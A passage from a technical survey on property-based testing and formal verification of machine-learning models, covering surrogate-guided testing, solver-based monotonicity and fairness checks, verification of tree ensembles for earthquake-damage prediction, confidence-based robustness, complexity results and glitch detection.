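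Automata suit systems that respond to sequences of inputs, but many programs only calculate an output from some numbers. Meinke used overlapping pieces of polynomials as surrogates for such programs in 2004, and extended the method to functions of several variables with Niu in 2010. According to Rahman and Eisty, Papadopoulos and Walkinshaw trained decision trees on program runs in 2015 and used Z3 to generate inputs for the trees' branches. Verification-based testing shares most of this approach, but Sharma and Wehrheim use the solver to find inputs that break a stated property rather than to cover the tree. Sharma and colleagues describe their 2022 method for black-box functions as a form of learning-based testing too.

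Fairness researchers had also started using decision trees. In *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018), Aggarwal, Lohia and colleagues use a local explainer to approximate a model's behaviour around one input with a small decision tree, often just a single path. They then reverse decisions on the path to generate new inputs, much as Sharma and Wehrheim do to vary their candidates.

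A local tree has to imitate the model only near one input, which is easier than imitating it everywhere. But it contains no information about distant inputs, so a solver can't use it to search the whole input space for a violation. *Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (2024) also tests fairness with decision trees that approximate the model, but generates test cases by sampling paths through them.

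### Surrogates without a solver

Much of the recent work uses surrogates to save time rather than to give a solver something to search. Testing a drone or a robot often requires a slow simulation, and a surrogate can predict which simulations are worth running. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) uses a surrogate to estimate how close a drone will come to an obstacle. Choosing tests by this estimate raised the share of critical tests from about 10% to 42%.

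For agents that learn by trial and error, the surrogate can predict how likely the agent is to fail in a given environment. Searching only for the likeliest failures may keep finding versions of the same one, so *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) also favors test environments that differ from one another.

*DreamTest* (2026) replaces the single prediction with a simulator. It learns from the agent's training log how the environment responds to the agent, then runs each test in the simulator. On three tasks, its best version found 22% to 79% more new failures than the strongest alternative with the same test budget. Unlike a solver checking a tree, none of these methods can prove that the surrogate has no failures, but they can handle systems that would be very hard to write as a formula.

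Language models can now write surrogates as well. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave GPT-6 Astra query access to 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. For each model, GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula that imitates it and a list of its problems. The formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs on average, but they were long, with a median of 128 terms.

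Liu and Yang had planted a flaw in 24 of the models. In eight of these, they reversed the effect of a known risk factor on the predicted risk. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the weakest reversal. A script written specifically for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check failed a test on the model itself. Most of the failed reports described real effects that were too small or too local to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. They recommend having a program check each report on the model before a person reads it, as verification-based testing does with its candidates.

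## Experiments on solver-guided and random testing

Training a surrogate and running a solver takes more work than testing the model on random pairs. Sharma and Wehrheim tested whether the extra work is worthwhile in a 2020 study and, with various colleagues, in two more studies in 2021 and 2022. In each, they compared their own solver-guided method with other tools on fairly small models.

### The rival methods

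One baseline in the 2020 study was Hypothesis, the Python tool for property-based testing. Its built-in generators cover only common data types, such as integers and lists. Durelli, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Property-based Testing for Machine Learning Models* that people who test learned models therefore have to write their own generators or derive properties from the data.

The other rival, adaptive random testing, spreads the tests as evenly as possible over the input space. The idea is that failures often cluster, so a test close to one that has passed is less likely to reveal anything. Sharma and Wehrheim wrote a version for monotonicity:

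```
tests = 100 random pairs that meet the precondition
while there are fewer than 1,000 tests:
    pool = 50 new random pairs that meet the precondition
    for each pair in pool: find the distance to its nearest pair in tests
    add the pair with the largest such distance to tests
run the model on the tests
```

This requires a distance between two pairs of inputs, rather than between two inputs. Sharma and Wehrheim count two pairs as different if the gap within one pair is much wider than the gap within the other, or if the pairs lie in different places:

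dist((x, x′), (z, z′)) = |Euc(x, x′) − Euc(z, z′)| / 2 + Euc(m, n) / 2

Euc is the straight-line distance, m is the midpoint of x and x′, and n is the midpoint of z and z′. Suppose the loan applicants in one pair both have an income of 30, with contracts of 8 and 10, and those in another pair both have an income of 34, with contracts of 8 and 16. The gaps within the pairs are 2 and 8, which differ by 6, and the midpoints, (30, 9) and (34, 12), are 5 apart. The distance between the pairs is therefore 6/2 + 5/2 = 5.5.

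Sharma and Wehrheim call this a metric, which would mean that two different pairs never have a distance of 0. But the formula ignores the direction in which a pair points. Take these two pairs from the loan example:

| | Lower applicant | Higher applicant | Gap | Midpoint | Loan tree's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises | income 30, contract 10 | income 32, contract 10 | 2 | (31, 10) | medium, medium |
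| Contract rises | income 31, contract 9 | income 31, contract 11 | 2 | (31, 10) | high, medium |

The distance between them is 0. If the method has already tried the pair in which income rises, it will treat the other pair as a repeat and almost certainly skip it, even though the skipped pair is a violation. This can't happen when the tester checks weak monotonicity in one feature, because all the pairs change in the same direction. But the 2020 study checked groups of features, so its version of adaptive random testing was probably somewhat weaker than it could have been.

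### Violations in 90 models

Sharma and Wehrheim trained 90 models by applying nine learning algorithms to ten public data sets. Eight of the algorithms came from the Python library scikit-learn. The ninth was LightGBM, which builds many decision trees, adds up their outputs, and can impose monotonicity constraints during training.

The data sets had between 4 and 24 features and between 205 and 32,561 rows. The largest, Adult, comes from census records, and models trained on it predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Sharma and Wehrheim tested for weak group monotonicity in features they chose based on earlier work and their own assumptions about each subject. For Adult, they chose age, education, weekly working hours and capital gains.

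Each method could run up to 1,000 tests on a model and stopped at the first violation. Because all three methods involve chance, Sharma and Wehrheim ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results. The table shows the number of models, out of ten per algorithm, in which each method found a violation.

| Learning algorithm | Solver-guided | Adaptive random | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 9 | 9 | 7 |
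| Random forest | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Support vector machine | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| AdaBoost | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Gradient boosting | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Neural network | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Naive Bayes | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| LightGBM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 68 | 58 | 42 |

Nobody knows how many of the 90 models were really monotone, so these totals can't be turned into detection rates. But the two random methods found violations in nine models where the solver-guided method found none, which means at least 77 models were not monotone. The solver-guided method caught 88% of those 77, adaptive random testing 75% and Hypothesis 55%. Only 26 were caught by all three methods.

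Many of the violations must have been rare among the pairs that the random methods drew. If one pair in 100 is a violation, 1,000 independent random tests will almost always find at least one, but if only one pair in 1,000 is, they will find none 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A solver doesn't depend on chance in this way, as long as the surrogate reproduces the fault.

The reason adaptive random testing did better than Hypothesis is less clear. Sharma and Wehrheim credit the distance formula, which covers the input space more systematically. But the two methods also generate their pairs with different code, so the advantage could come from the generator. Sharma and Wehrheim did not try the obvious control, which is to draw 1,000 pairs with the generator from adaptive random testing and skip the distances.

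The researchers could have checked some of the models for monotonicity violations by inspecting their parameters. A two-class logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and compares the sum with a threshold, so it can violate monotonicity only if one of the chosen features has a negative weight. On Adult, the solver-guided method retrained its surrogate an average of 37 times before it found a violation in the logistic regression, although checking four weights would have shown whether to expect one. A tester with only query access can't inspect the weights, but researchers comparing testing methods can, and they could have used the weights to check some of the methods' results.

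### Where the solver-guided method fell behind

The nine models in which only the random methods found violations all came from the ERA and ESL data sets. Sharma and Wehrheim's retraining table shows that, excluding LightGBM, the solver-guided method found violations in two of the eight ERA models, and the random methods found them in the other six. On ESL, the solver-guided method also found violations in two of eight models, and the random methods found them in three more.

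On the remaining eight data sets, the solver-guided method found violations in 62 of the 64 ordinary models, and the random methods found none in the other two. The solver-guided method led overall despite doing poorly on ERA and ESL, where the models' accuracy was below 62% even on their own training data, and below 30% for ERA. If the method finds no violations in a model with such low accuracy, a tester should probably also run random tests, which take little effort.

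The surrogate usually needed little retraining. In 27 models, the first surrogate led to a real violation without any retraining. In 61 of the 68 models with a violation, the search averaged ten retrainings or fewer. Most candidates were still false. When Sharma and Wehrheim let the search continue past the first violation, at most about half of the candidates for strong monotonicity were real, and at most about a quarter of those for weak monotonicity.

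### What the tests cost

Sharma and Wehrheim also report that their method needed the fewest tests and the least time. The test count overstates the method's advantage in two ways.

It leaves out the predictions that the tester collects to train the first surrogate. Those are also calls to the model, and a tester who pays a vendor for each call would have to count them. Sharma and Wehrheim don't report how many there were, so readers can't compare the methods at an equal number of calls.

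An immediate stop also counts as a success. On the seven models whose first surrogate was already monotone, the method ran no tests and so recorded zero failed attempts, while a random method that finds nothing records up to 1,000. The published figures are averages over ten data sets, so one such stop can lower an algorithm's average by as much as 100.

The time advantage is more believable, at least over adaptive random testing. That method generates all its tests before running any of them, which takes about 25 million distance calculations for at most 2,000 calls to the model. It therefore took about as long on a model with an obvious fault as on one with none. The comparison would be different for a large model that takes a second per call, because those calls would take up most of every method's running time.

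### Two models that should have been monotone

Sharma and Wehrheim trained the ten LightGBM models in the table under constraints that should have made them monotone. The solver-guided method still found violations in two, one trained on the Automobile data and one on Auto-MPG, after an average of 35 and 18 retrainings respectively. The random methods found none. Every reported violation comes from running the model itself, so these aren't artefacts of the surrogate.

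The constraints apply to single features, while the property concerned a group. But a model that is weakly monotone in each feature is also weakly monotone in the group, so at least one of the single-feature constraints must have failed.

LightGBM's users had noticed problems with its constraints around that time, but mostly different ones. CharlesAuguste (2019), in *Less restrictive monotone constraints*, complained that the library enforced them too strictly, which reduces accuracy but shouldn't cause violations. The following year, maurever (2020), in *Monotone constraint with Quantile distribution does not work correctly*, posted a model that broke its constraint. One of LightGBM's maintainers confirmed that this happens with certain training objectives, including quantile and mean absolute error, because the library recalculates each leaf's output independently after building a tree.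 But those objectives are for predicting numbers, and Sharma and Wehrheim trained classifiers.

LightGBM's documentation also warns that the library can't constrain a categorical feature (one whose values are names rather than numbers), as a reply in the forum thread *Quantile loss function in lightGBM* points out. This could matter for the Automobile data if one of the ten features in its group was declared categorical.

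A more promising explanation is the number of classes. With two classes, a single score decides the prediction, so if the score never falls as a feature rises, neither does the class. With three or more, each class has its own score and the highest wins. A contributor to *Monotonicity constraints in the multinomial case*, a forum thread about the similar library XGBoost, explains that the constraint there applies to the score from each tree. That isn't enough, as a made-up loan model shows:

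| Class | Score with contract 9 | Score with contract 10 |
|---|---|---|
| no | 1 | 6 |
| medium | 2 | 5 |
| high | 3 | 4 |

Every score rises with the contract, as the constraint requires, but the predicted loan drops from "high" to "no". Scikit-learn avoids this problem because its boosting code, *Fast Gradient Boosting decision trees for classification and regression*, stops with an error if a user requests monotonicity constraints with more than two classes.

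This would fit Auto-MPG, where the target is fuel consumption. Training a classifier on it requires dividing the values into classes, and there may well have been more than two. But Sharma and Wehrheim don't report the number of classes or the training objective. The Car-evaluation data has four classes, and no method found a violation in its LightGBM model, so having several classes would allow a violation but not guarantee one. Nobody seems to have established what caused the two failures.

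The 2020 result also can't show how a current version of LightGBM behaves, because later that year *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) proposed two new ways for LightGBM to enforce its constraints. The result is still a reason to test a model even when its training method is supposed to guarantee the property.

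### MLCheck on fairness

In 2021, Sharma and colleagues used MLCheck to test for fairness, relationships between classes, and planted triggers. Fairness was the hardest of the three comparisons because the competing methods were specialised for it. They included SG, by Aggarwal and colleagues, which reverses decisions on small local trees, and AEQUITAS, which looks for discrimination at random and then searches near whatever it finds.

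In the text, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge one exception to MLCheck's lead, a random forest trained on Adult. Their tables disagree. MLCheck is ahead on that model, and SG is ahead on two others:

| Model | Violations found by MLCheck | Violations found by SG |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 214.00 | 225.48 |
| Random forest, Credit | 154.57 | 251.42 |

The gap on the decision tree is small, at about 5%, but MLCheck did clearly worse on the Credit random forest, where SG found 63% more violations.

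Some of MLCheck's wins are also less impressive than they look. For one model trained with a fairness-aware algorithm, the tables give both SG and AEQUITAS a score of 0.00 because neither tool could run on that model. These zeros are evidence that MLCheck works with more kinds of model, but not that its search is better.

Violation counts are an unreliable measure for comparing tools, because the way MLCheck generates extra candidates can turn one unfair rule in a model into dozens of nearly identical pairs. A tool that found three separate faults once each would have a lower count. The fairness results do support the modest claim that a general tool, with the property supplied by the user, can perform about as well as tools built for that property alone.

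### Class relationships and planted triggers

The class relationships were rules such as "every dog is an animal", which a multilabel classifier can break in a single run. Random testing is easier here than for monotonicity because it doesn't need matching pairs of inputs. But an input tests the rule only if the model labels it a dog, so if few random inputs get that label, most tests pass without checking the rule. A solver can search directly for inputs that the surrogate labels a dog but not an animal.

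To test for planted triggers, Sharma and colleagues used images with 100 features. Hypothesis stopped with an error on these images and produced no results, and the researchers could only guess at the cause. The size of the inputs is a plausible cause, because Hypothesis aborts a test if generating the inputs takes too long. It also aborts if the precondition rejects too many inputs, which can easily happen if the tester writes the trigger as a filter on random images, since hardly any random image contains it.

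Either way, the error is not evidence that random testing misses such violations. A tester could write a generator that draws a random image and paints the trigger onto it, so that every image meets the precondition. Comparing against that generator would have been more informative than a crash.

MLCheck failed on the images with a decision tree as its surrogate but succeeded with a small neural network. This is probably because an image classifier's output depends on many pixels together, and a tree, which checks one feature at a time, approximates such a model poorly.

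The solver can handle a network surrogate here partly because a trigger property can concern a single run, which requires only one copy of the surrogate. Monotonicity requires two copies, which squares the number of possible cases. The success with triggers therefore doesn't imply that a network surrogate would work as well for monotonicity on images.

### Eleven properties of numeric functions

The 2022 study tested models that output numbers instead of classes. In *Property-Driven Black-Box Testing of Numeric Functions*, Sharma, Melnikov and colleagues (2023) summarise its results for four learned functions that combine several numbers into one, as an average does. They tested each function for 11 properties with both MLCheck and Hypothesis, giving 44 cases per tool. The table shows the number of properties for which each tool found a violation.

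| Function | MLCheck | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| L-OWA | 5 | 5 |
| L-Uni | 6 | 2 |
| LAF | 10 | 9 |
| DeepSet | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 31 | 23 |

The printed totals are 30 and 22, but the individual results for DeepSet add up to 31 and 23. The tools differ by eight cases under either count.

MLCheck found a violation in every case where Hypothesis did, and in eight more. Four of the eight came from one function, L-Uni, where Hypothesis missed violations of monotonicity and three other properties. Two others concerned additivity, which requires the aggregate of x + y to equal the aggregate of x plus the aggregate of y. Refuting additivity therefore takes three runs. The solver made no difference on L-OWA.

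These violations aren't necessarily faults. Two of the properties are conjunction, which requires the result to be no larger than the smallest input, and disjunction, which requires it to be no smaller than the largest. A correct average can violate both, as when it returns 3 for inputs 2 and 4. No function can satisfy both properties when two inputs differ. The study is best read as a comparison of how well the methods find counterexamples. Read that way, it supports the claim by Sharma and colleagues that their method is more effective than standard property-based testing, but only weakly, because it covers just four functions and one competing method.

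Neither tool found a violation of symmetry, the requirement that the order of the inputs not matter. This is expected for DeepSet, a kind of network designed to ignore order.

### Later comparisons

No independent team appears to have repeated the 90-model experiment, and later work has mostly studied other questions. In 2025, Isychev and colleagues compared LaZ with Nomos, but both generate inputs without a solver, so the results don't show whether to use random pairs or a surrogate.

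Durelli and colleagues come closer, since they combine a surrogate tree with Hypothesis. Their tool finds the range of feature values that leads to each leaf, has Hypothesis generate random inputs in that range, and checks that the model predicts the leaf's class. In a tree for classifying irises, for example, one leaf covers flowers with petals up to 4.95 cm long and between 0.80 and 1.65 cm wide, and the model should classify all of them as *Iris versicolor*. They found the resulting tests potentially more thorough than more common ways of evaluating a model.

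But their properties come from the tree, whereas in MLCheck the user specifies them. If the model disagrees with a leaf, the tree may be wrong, so a failed test is weaker evidence of a fault in the model than a violation of monotonicity is. The same generator could instead draw pairs of inputs from every combination of leaves and check a user's property on them. That would test whether the advantage in the 2020 study came from the solver or just from using a tree to guide the choice of inputs.

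## Proving a property on the model itself

A bank that trained its own model can read the model's rules, so it can give the solver the model itself instead of a surrogate. Any values the solver finds then violate the property in the bank's model, and an answer of "unsatisfiable" proves that the model has the property throughout the range the query covers.

The formula has to match the model exactly and be small enough for the solver to finish. Researchers have met both requirements for ensembles of hundreds of trees and for neural networks with a few dozen neurons.

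### A sum of trees as one formula

Many of the models that people use on tables of data are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. The score of an ensemble with T trees is

f(x) = β + h₁(x) + … + h_T(x)

where β is a constant and hₜ(x) is the number at the leaf that x reaches in tree t. With two classes, the model predicts "yes" if the score is positive.

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, translated ensembles that predict a kind of earthquake damage. In lateral spreading, shaking liquefies the soil and the ground slides sideways towards a riverbank or other free face. Kumar writes each tree as a nested if-then-else term. This simplified example has two trees. Depth is the depth of the groundwater in metres, shaking is the peak ground acceleration in multiples of gravity (g), and distance is the number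 of kilometres to the nearest free face:

```
h1 = if depth < 2.5 then (if shaking < 0.42 then  0.3 else 0.5)
                    else (if shaking < 0.42 then -0.1 else 0.05)
h2 = if distance < 1.0 then 0.2 else -0.3
```

Suppose the model should never predict spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 m. The solver searches for values with `depth > 5` and `h1 + h2 > 0`. When the depth is over 5, h1 is either −0.1 or 0.05. If the distance is also under 1 km, h2 is 0.2 and the sum is positive either way, so the model violates the rule at every such site.

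The arithmetic is linear because each question compares one feature with a constant and each leaf holds a constant. Comparing pairs of leaves is enough for a single tree but not for an ensemble, whose score depends on one leaf from every tree. Kumar's main model has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total, which allows up to about 10¹³⁷ combinations. Nearly all of them are impossible because the trees use the same four features and their conditions contradict one another. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into at most about 100 billion boxes, each with a constant score. That limit grows exponentially with the number of features, so an ensemble with 40 features could have far more boxes.

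Two details can make the translation inaccurate. XGBoost, the library Kumar used, stores the constant β separately from the trees, and leaving it out shifts every score. The library also stores numbers with limited precision, so a threshold of 0.42 becomes about 0.419999987, and an input between the two values takes a different branch in the model than in a translation that uses 0.42. Kumar rounded the solver's numbers in the same way and ran every violation on the actual model to confirm the scores agreed.

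### Four rules for earthquake damage

The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, and the ground spread at 42% of them. An earlier study had found that an XGBoost model trained on these data sometimes predicted less spreading when the shaking was stronger. Kumar turned that concern and three others into rules:

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A | If the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, don't predict spreading |
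| B | Stronger shaking, with all else equal, never lowers the score |
| C | If the nearest free face is over 2.5 km away and shaking is under 0.35 g, don't predict spreading |
| D | The same as C, but only where the slope is under 0.1% |

Rule B is weak monotonicity, a 2-safety property, while each of the other rules concerns only a single run. The thresholds suit Christchurch and would need adjusting elsewhere. Each query covers a range of inputs that includes all but two of the sites.

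Besides XGBoost models, Kumar checked Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs), which add up one curve per feature and one surface per pair of features. The curves and surfaces are made of flat steps, so they translate into if-then-else terms too.

| Model | Accuracy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| XGBoost, monotone in three features | 69.3% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
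| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| EBM, monotone in all four features | 67.2% | violated | proved | proved | proved |

Monotonicity constraints make the model satisfy rule B because they control the direction in which a feature moves the score, but they don't control the score's level. The constrained XGBoost model still predicts spreading at a site with groundwater 5.014 m deep, because the site is only 11 m from a free face and that outweighs the depth. The last model in the table breaks rule A only narrowly, with a predicted probability of 50.3% at a site 3 m from a free face. One of its three proofs is redundant, since any model that satisfies C also satisfies D.

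The violations differ greatly in size. Kumar evaluated the unconstrained XGBoost model at 1.6 billion evenly spaced points and found no violation of rule C, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lie in a strip only 5 m wide, between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the nearest free face, and the grid points were more than 16 m apart in that direction. With a limit of 2.51 km instead of 2.5 km, there might have been no violation. The violations of rule A are more serious. The same model violated rule A at every depth limit Kumar tried from 3 to 6 m, and in one case predicted spreading with 91% probability where the groundwater was 5.65 m deep.

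An engineer can't judge the size of a fault from the violation a solver returns, because the solver stops at any values that satisfy the formula, and these may not be the worst. For rule A with its limit of 5 m, Kumar reports one violation with a score of 0.065 (52% probability) and another with a score of 1.405 (80%).

Explanation tools are not much help either. Kumar applied SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features, to the site with the 91% prediction. SHAP ranked groundwater depth last of the four features. The ranking was accurate, since the model hardly used depth there. But an engineer who read only the ranking would see a steep site with strong shaking and find the prediction reasonable.

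### What the proofs cost in accuracy

Kumar trained 33 variants with different numbers and depths of trees and different EBM settings. In this comparison, Kumar tested only rule B, by varying the shaking at each of 120 sampled sites. No variant was more than 80% accurate and also followed the rule at every sampled site. Unconstrained variants reached accuracies of 74.0% to 84.2% and almost always failed. Constrained variants passed at every sampled site, with accuracies of 67.2% to 70.5%. Kumar checked all four rules on only the five models in the table, and none of those satisfied all four.

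A model that always predicts "no spreading" would satisfy every rule and be right about 58% of the time. The fully constrained EBM lost more than half of the unconstrained EBM's advantage over that baseline. Most of the loss came with rule B, as constraining shaking alone lowered the EBM's accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. This may be partly because all the sites come from one earthquake. The strength of the shaking then also carries information about where a site is, and a constrained model can't use all of it.

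Rules A and C should be much easier to satisfy. An engineer could take the constrained XGBoost model and cap its score at zero wherever either rule forbids a prediction of spreading. The capped model would satisfy A, C and D by construction. It would also still satisfy rule B, because the cap for rule C lowers scores only where shaking is weak, and the cap for rule A applies equally at every strength of shaking. Only four training sites fall under rule C, and the ground didn't spread at any of them. Kumar mentions capping as a possible extension but didn't try it.

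### One tree at a time

Rule B took the longest to prove directly. The query needs two copies of the whole ensemble, and the solver took 480 seconds to show that the constrained XGBoost model satisfies the rule. Kumar then proved this in 0.6 seconds by checking each of the 100 trees separately.

The shortcut works because inequalities add up. Take two sites x and x′ that differ only in that x′ has stronger shaking. If hₜ(x) ≤ hₜ(x′) for every tree, then

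β + h₁(x) + … + h₁₀₀(x) ≤ β + h₁(x′) + … + h₁₀₀(x′)

so the whole ensemble is monotone. Each tree is small enough to check by comparing its leaves, without a solver.

The per-tree proof also holds when the computer rounds while adding the trees' outputs, because rounding can make two different sums equal but can't reverse their order. A direct proof with exact fractions doesn't rule out a tiny drop in the sum from rounding.

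But a model can be monotone even if some of its trees are not:

| | Shaking under 0.45 g | Shaking of 0.45 g or more |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Tree 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Tree 1 fails the check, but the sum of the trees still rises. A failed per-tree check therefore doesn't settle whether the ensemble is monotone, and the tester has to go back to the direct query. Kumar concludes that the unconstrained EBM is not monotone because its curve for shaking falls in 272 places, but overlooks that a surface for shaking and another feature could offset each fall. The conclusion is still right, because the scores of unconstrained EBMs fell at nearly all of the sampled sites.

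The shortcut suits models trained by a library under monotonicity constraints, since the library is supposed to make every tree monotone. It takes half a second to confirm that the library enforced the constraints, and this is worth doing because the two LightGBM models violated theirs. The shortcut applies to a single score, so it can't prove monotonicity for a prediction that depends on which of several class scores is highest.

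### Why robustness needs a confidence threshold

Khedr and Shoukry verified the fairness of neural networks with their product network, which combines two copies of the network. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to global robustness, which first required a better definition of that property.

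Under the obvious definition, any two inputs within a distance ε of each other must get the same class. If the input space is connected, meaning that it isn't split into separate pieces, only a model that gives every input the same class can satisfy this definition. For example, a model might give "no" to an applicant with an income of 20 and "high" to an otherwise identical applicant with an income of 60. If ε is 0.1, we can line up 401 such applicants with incomes of 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and so on up to 60.0. The two ends of the line get different classes, so the class must change between two neighbours. Those neighbours are only 0.1 apart, so they violate the property. The same argument works for any smaller ε, with more applicants in the line.

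A fairness rule has the same flaw if it allows the other features to differ slightly. The line then alternates between men and women, with a man at 20.0, a woman at 20.1 and a man at 20.2.

Athavale and colleagues repair the definition by excusing uncertain predictions. A classifier's last layer usually converts the scores z₁, …, zₙ of the n classes into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

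and the network's confidence, conf(x), is the largest of these. With a threshold κ, the new property is:

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, then M(x) = M(x′)

The class can still change between neighbours in the line, but only if the network's confidence is at most κ for both.

For example, suppose a two-class network changes its decision at an income of 30, and its confidence at a distance d from that point is 1/(1 + e^(−a·d)). Let ε be 1 and κ be 0.75. With a = 3, the network is 94% confident about an applicant who earns 30.9 and gives the opposite answer to one who earns 29.9, so it violates the property. With a = 0.5, its confidence stays below 63% within 1 of the boundary, so it satisfies the property.

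Both versions of this network make the same decisions. A developer could turn the failing version into the passing one by dividing all the scores by six before the softmax. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass trivially. A proof of this kind is informative only if the network's confidence roughly matches how often it is right.

### Networks of up to 50 neurons

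Athavale and colleagues used Marabou, a verifier for networks built from straight-line pieces. Softmax is curved, so they replaced it with an approximation made of 35 straight segments and a maximum. Apart from a small error due to the segments, the approximation can be off by up to

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

for n classes. This is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten, where the result would be useless. They accordingly limit the method to networks with two to five classes.

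They trained networks of up to 50 neurons on four data sets about people. The network for German Credit was robust above a confidence of 0.75, a threshold that they found by repeatedly halving the range in 45 seconds. The results for fairness varied more:

| Network | Sensitive feature | Threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | age | 0.5 | proved | 11 seconds |
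| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | violated | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | violated | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | violated | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 minutes |

The proof for COMPAS took about 400 times as long as finding a violation at a slightly lower threshold, because a proof has to rule out every pair of inputs and a violation needs only one. COMPAS has three classes, so the approximation matters. When the researchers ran the network on a pair Marabou had reported, the real confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969, fair above 0.999, and undecided in between. Fairness above 0.999 is a weak guarantee if the network is rarely that confident.

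Athavale and colleagues report that two other networks, trained on Adult and on law-school records, are robust at a confidence threshold of 0.5. These results look too good. Both networks have two classes, so their confidence is never below 0.5 and the threshold exempts almost nobody. The argument about the line of applicants rules out such robustness for any network that predicts both classes, unless its inputs fall into separate pieces. The approximation may have hidden some violations close to the boundary, where it can be off by up to 0.01. Or the networks may assign nearly everyone to the same class. The Adult network's 77% accuracy would be consistent with this, since about 76% of the people in Adult belong to the lower income class. Counting how often each network predicts each class would test this explanation.

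### How hard the problem is in general

Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no encoding is likely to make such proofs fast for every network. The result covers rules that combine features, such as the bank's rule that 10 of income makes up for one unit of contract length.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, "no" means the network isn't monotone, and the proof lists which neurons are active in each of the two copies. Once those choices are fixed, only linear inequalities remain, which are quick to solve.

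"Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP. In 2026, Wurm gave a version of the argument that uses only ReLU neurons. It starts from a logical formula, such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)", and the question of whether any choice of true and false for the letters makes it true. Wurm builds a network g(z) with one input per letter, whose output always lies between 0 and 1. If some choice makes the formula true, g reaches 1 for that choice. If none does, g is 0 for every input. One more input t, between 0 and 1, completes the network:

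M(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t)

If the formula can't be true, M is 0 everywhere and so is monotone in t. If it can, raising t from 0 to 1 on an input where g is 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so M is not monotone. A fast method for checking monotonicity could therefore also solve these formulas quickly, and through them thousands of other hard problems. Computer scientists widely believe no such method exists.

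Certifying a network's robustness around a given input is also co-NP-complete. Wurm concludes that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard, so the same solvers apply. The solvers do carry over, because a program can quickly translate one problem into the other. But the two problems are equally hard only in a loose sense. Checking monotonicity requires a second copy of the network, which can square the number of cases, and complexity classes don't reflect that difference.

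The hardness result concerns the worst case over all networks, not any particular one. Many real networks are far easier to check, especially if their developers built or trained them to be monotone. Anyone can check a violation by running the model twice, but the result implies that some monotone networks have no short proof of monotonicity unless NP and co-NP are equal.

Some related problems are even harder. For networks with smooth sigmoid neurons, Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is in the same complexity class as problems about polynomial equations over the real numbers, which explains why exact checkers are restricted to piecewise-linear networks. Deciding whether a trigger in a given part of the input can force a chosen class is one level above co-NP, because the checker must find a single trigger that works for all inputs.

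### Glitches

To prove monotonicity, a tester has to know which way the output should move. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) looks for a fault that is suspicious in either direction. For example, a university might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept an otherwise identical one with 8.65, which makes no sense whether higher grades should help or hurt.

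A glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in feature i, with x between the other two. The output at x must be either lower than both of the others or higher than both, and the change must be abrupt:

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ) ≥ α

The number α sets how abrupt a change must be to count as a glitch. Three runs are enough to show a glitch, so having no glitches above a given α is a 3-safety property. Monotone models have no glitches, but neither do some models that aren't monotone, such as the loan tree. Its prediction changes at most once as the contract grows, so a search for glitches would not reveal that it isn't monotone.

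Chandra and colleagues found a glitch in an XGBoost model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant. One of the model's features counts dents in the outlines of cells, and more dents usually mean a higher risk. When only this feature varied, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then jumped back up within a tiny range of its values. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

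The researchers argue that glitches are better evidence of a fault than robustness violations, because many robustness violations reflect a real boundary between classes. On one model, 2,341 of 2,352 robustness violations were near training examples of both classes, where a change of class is expected, and the model had no glitches near the tested points. But on another model, 333 violations had training examples of only one class nearby, and the search found no glitches there either. Either all 333 were harmless or the definition of a glitch is too narrow to include them.

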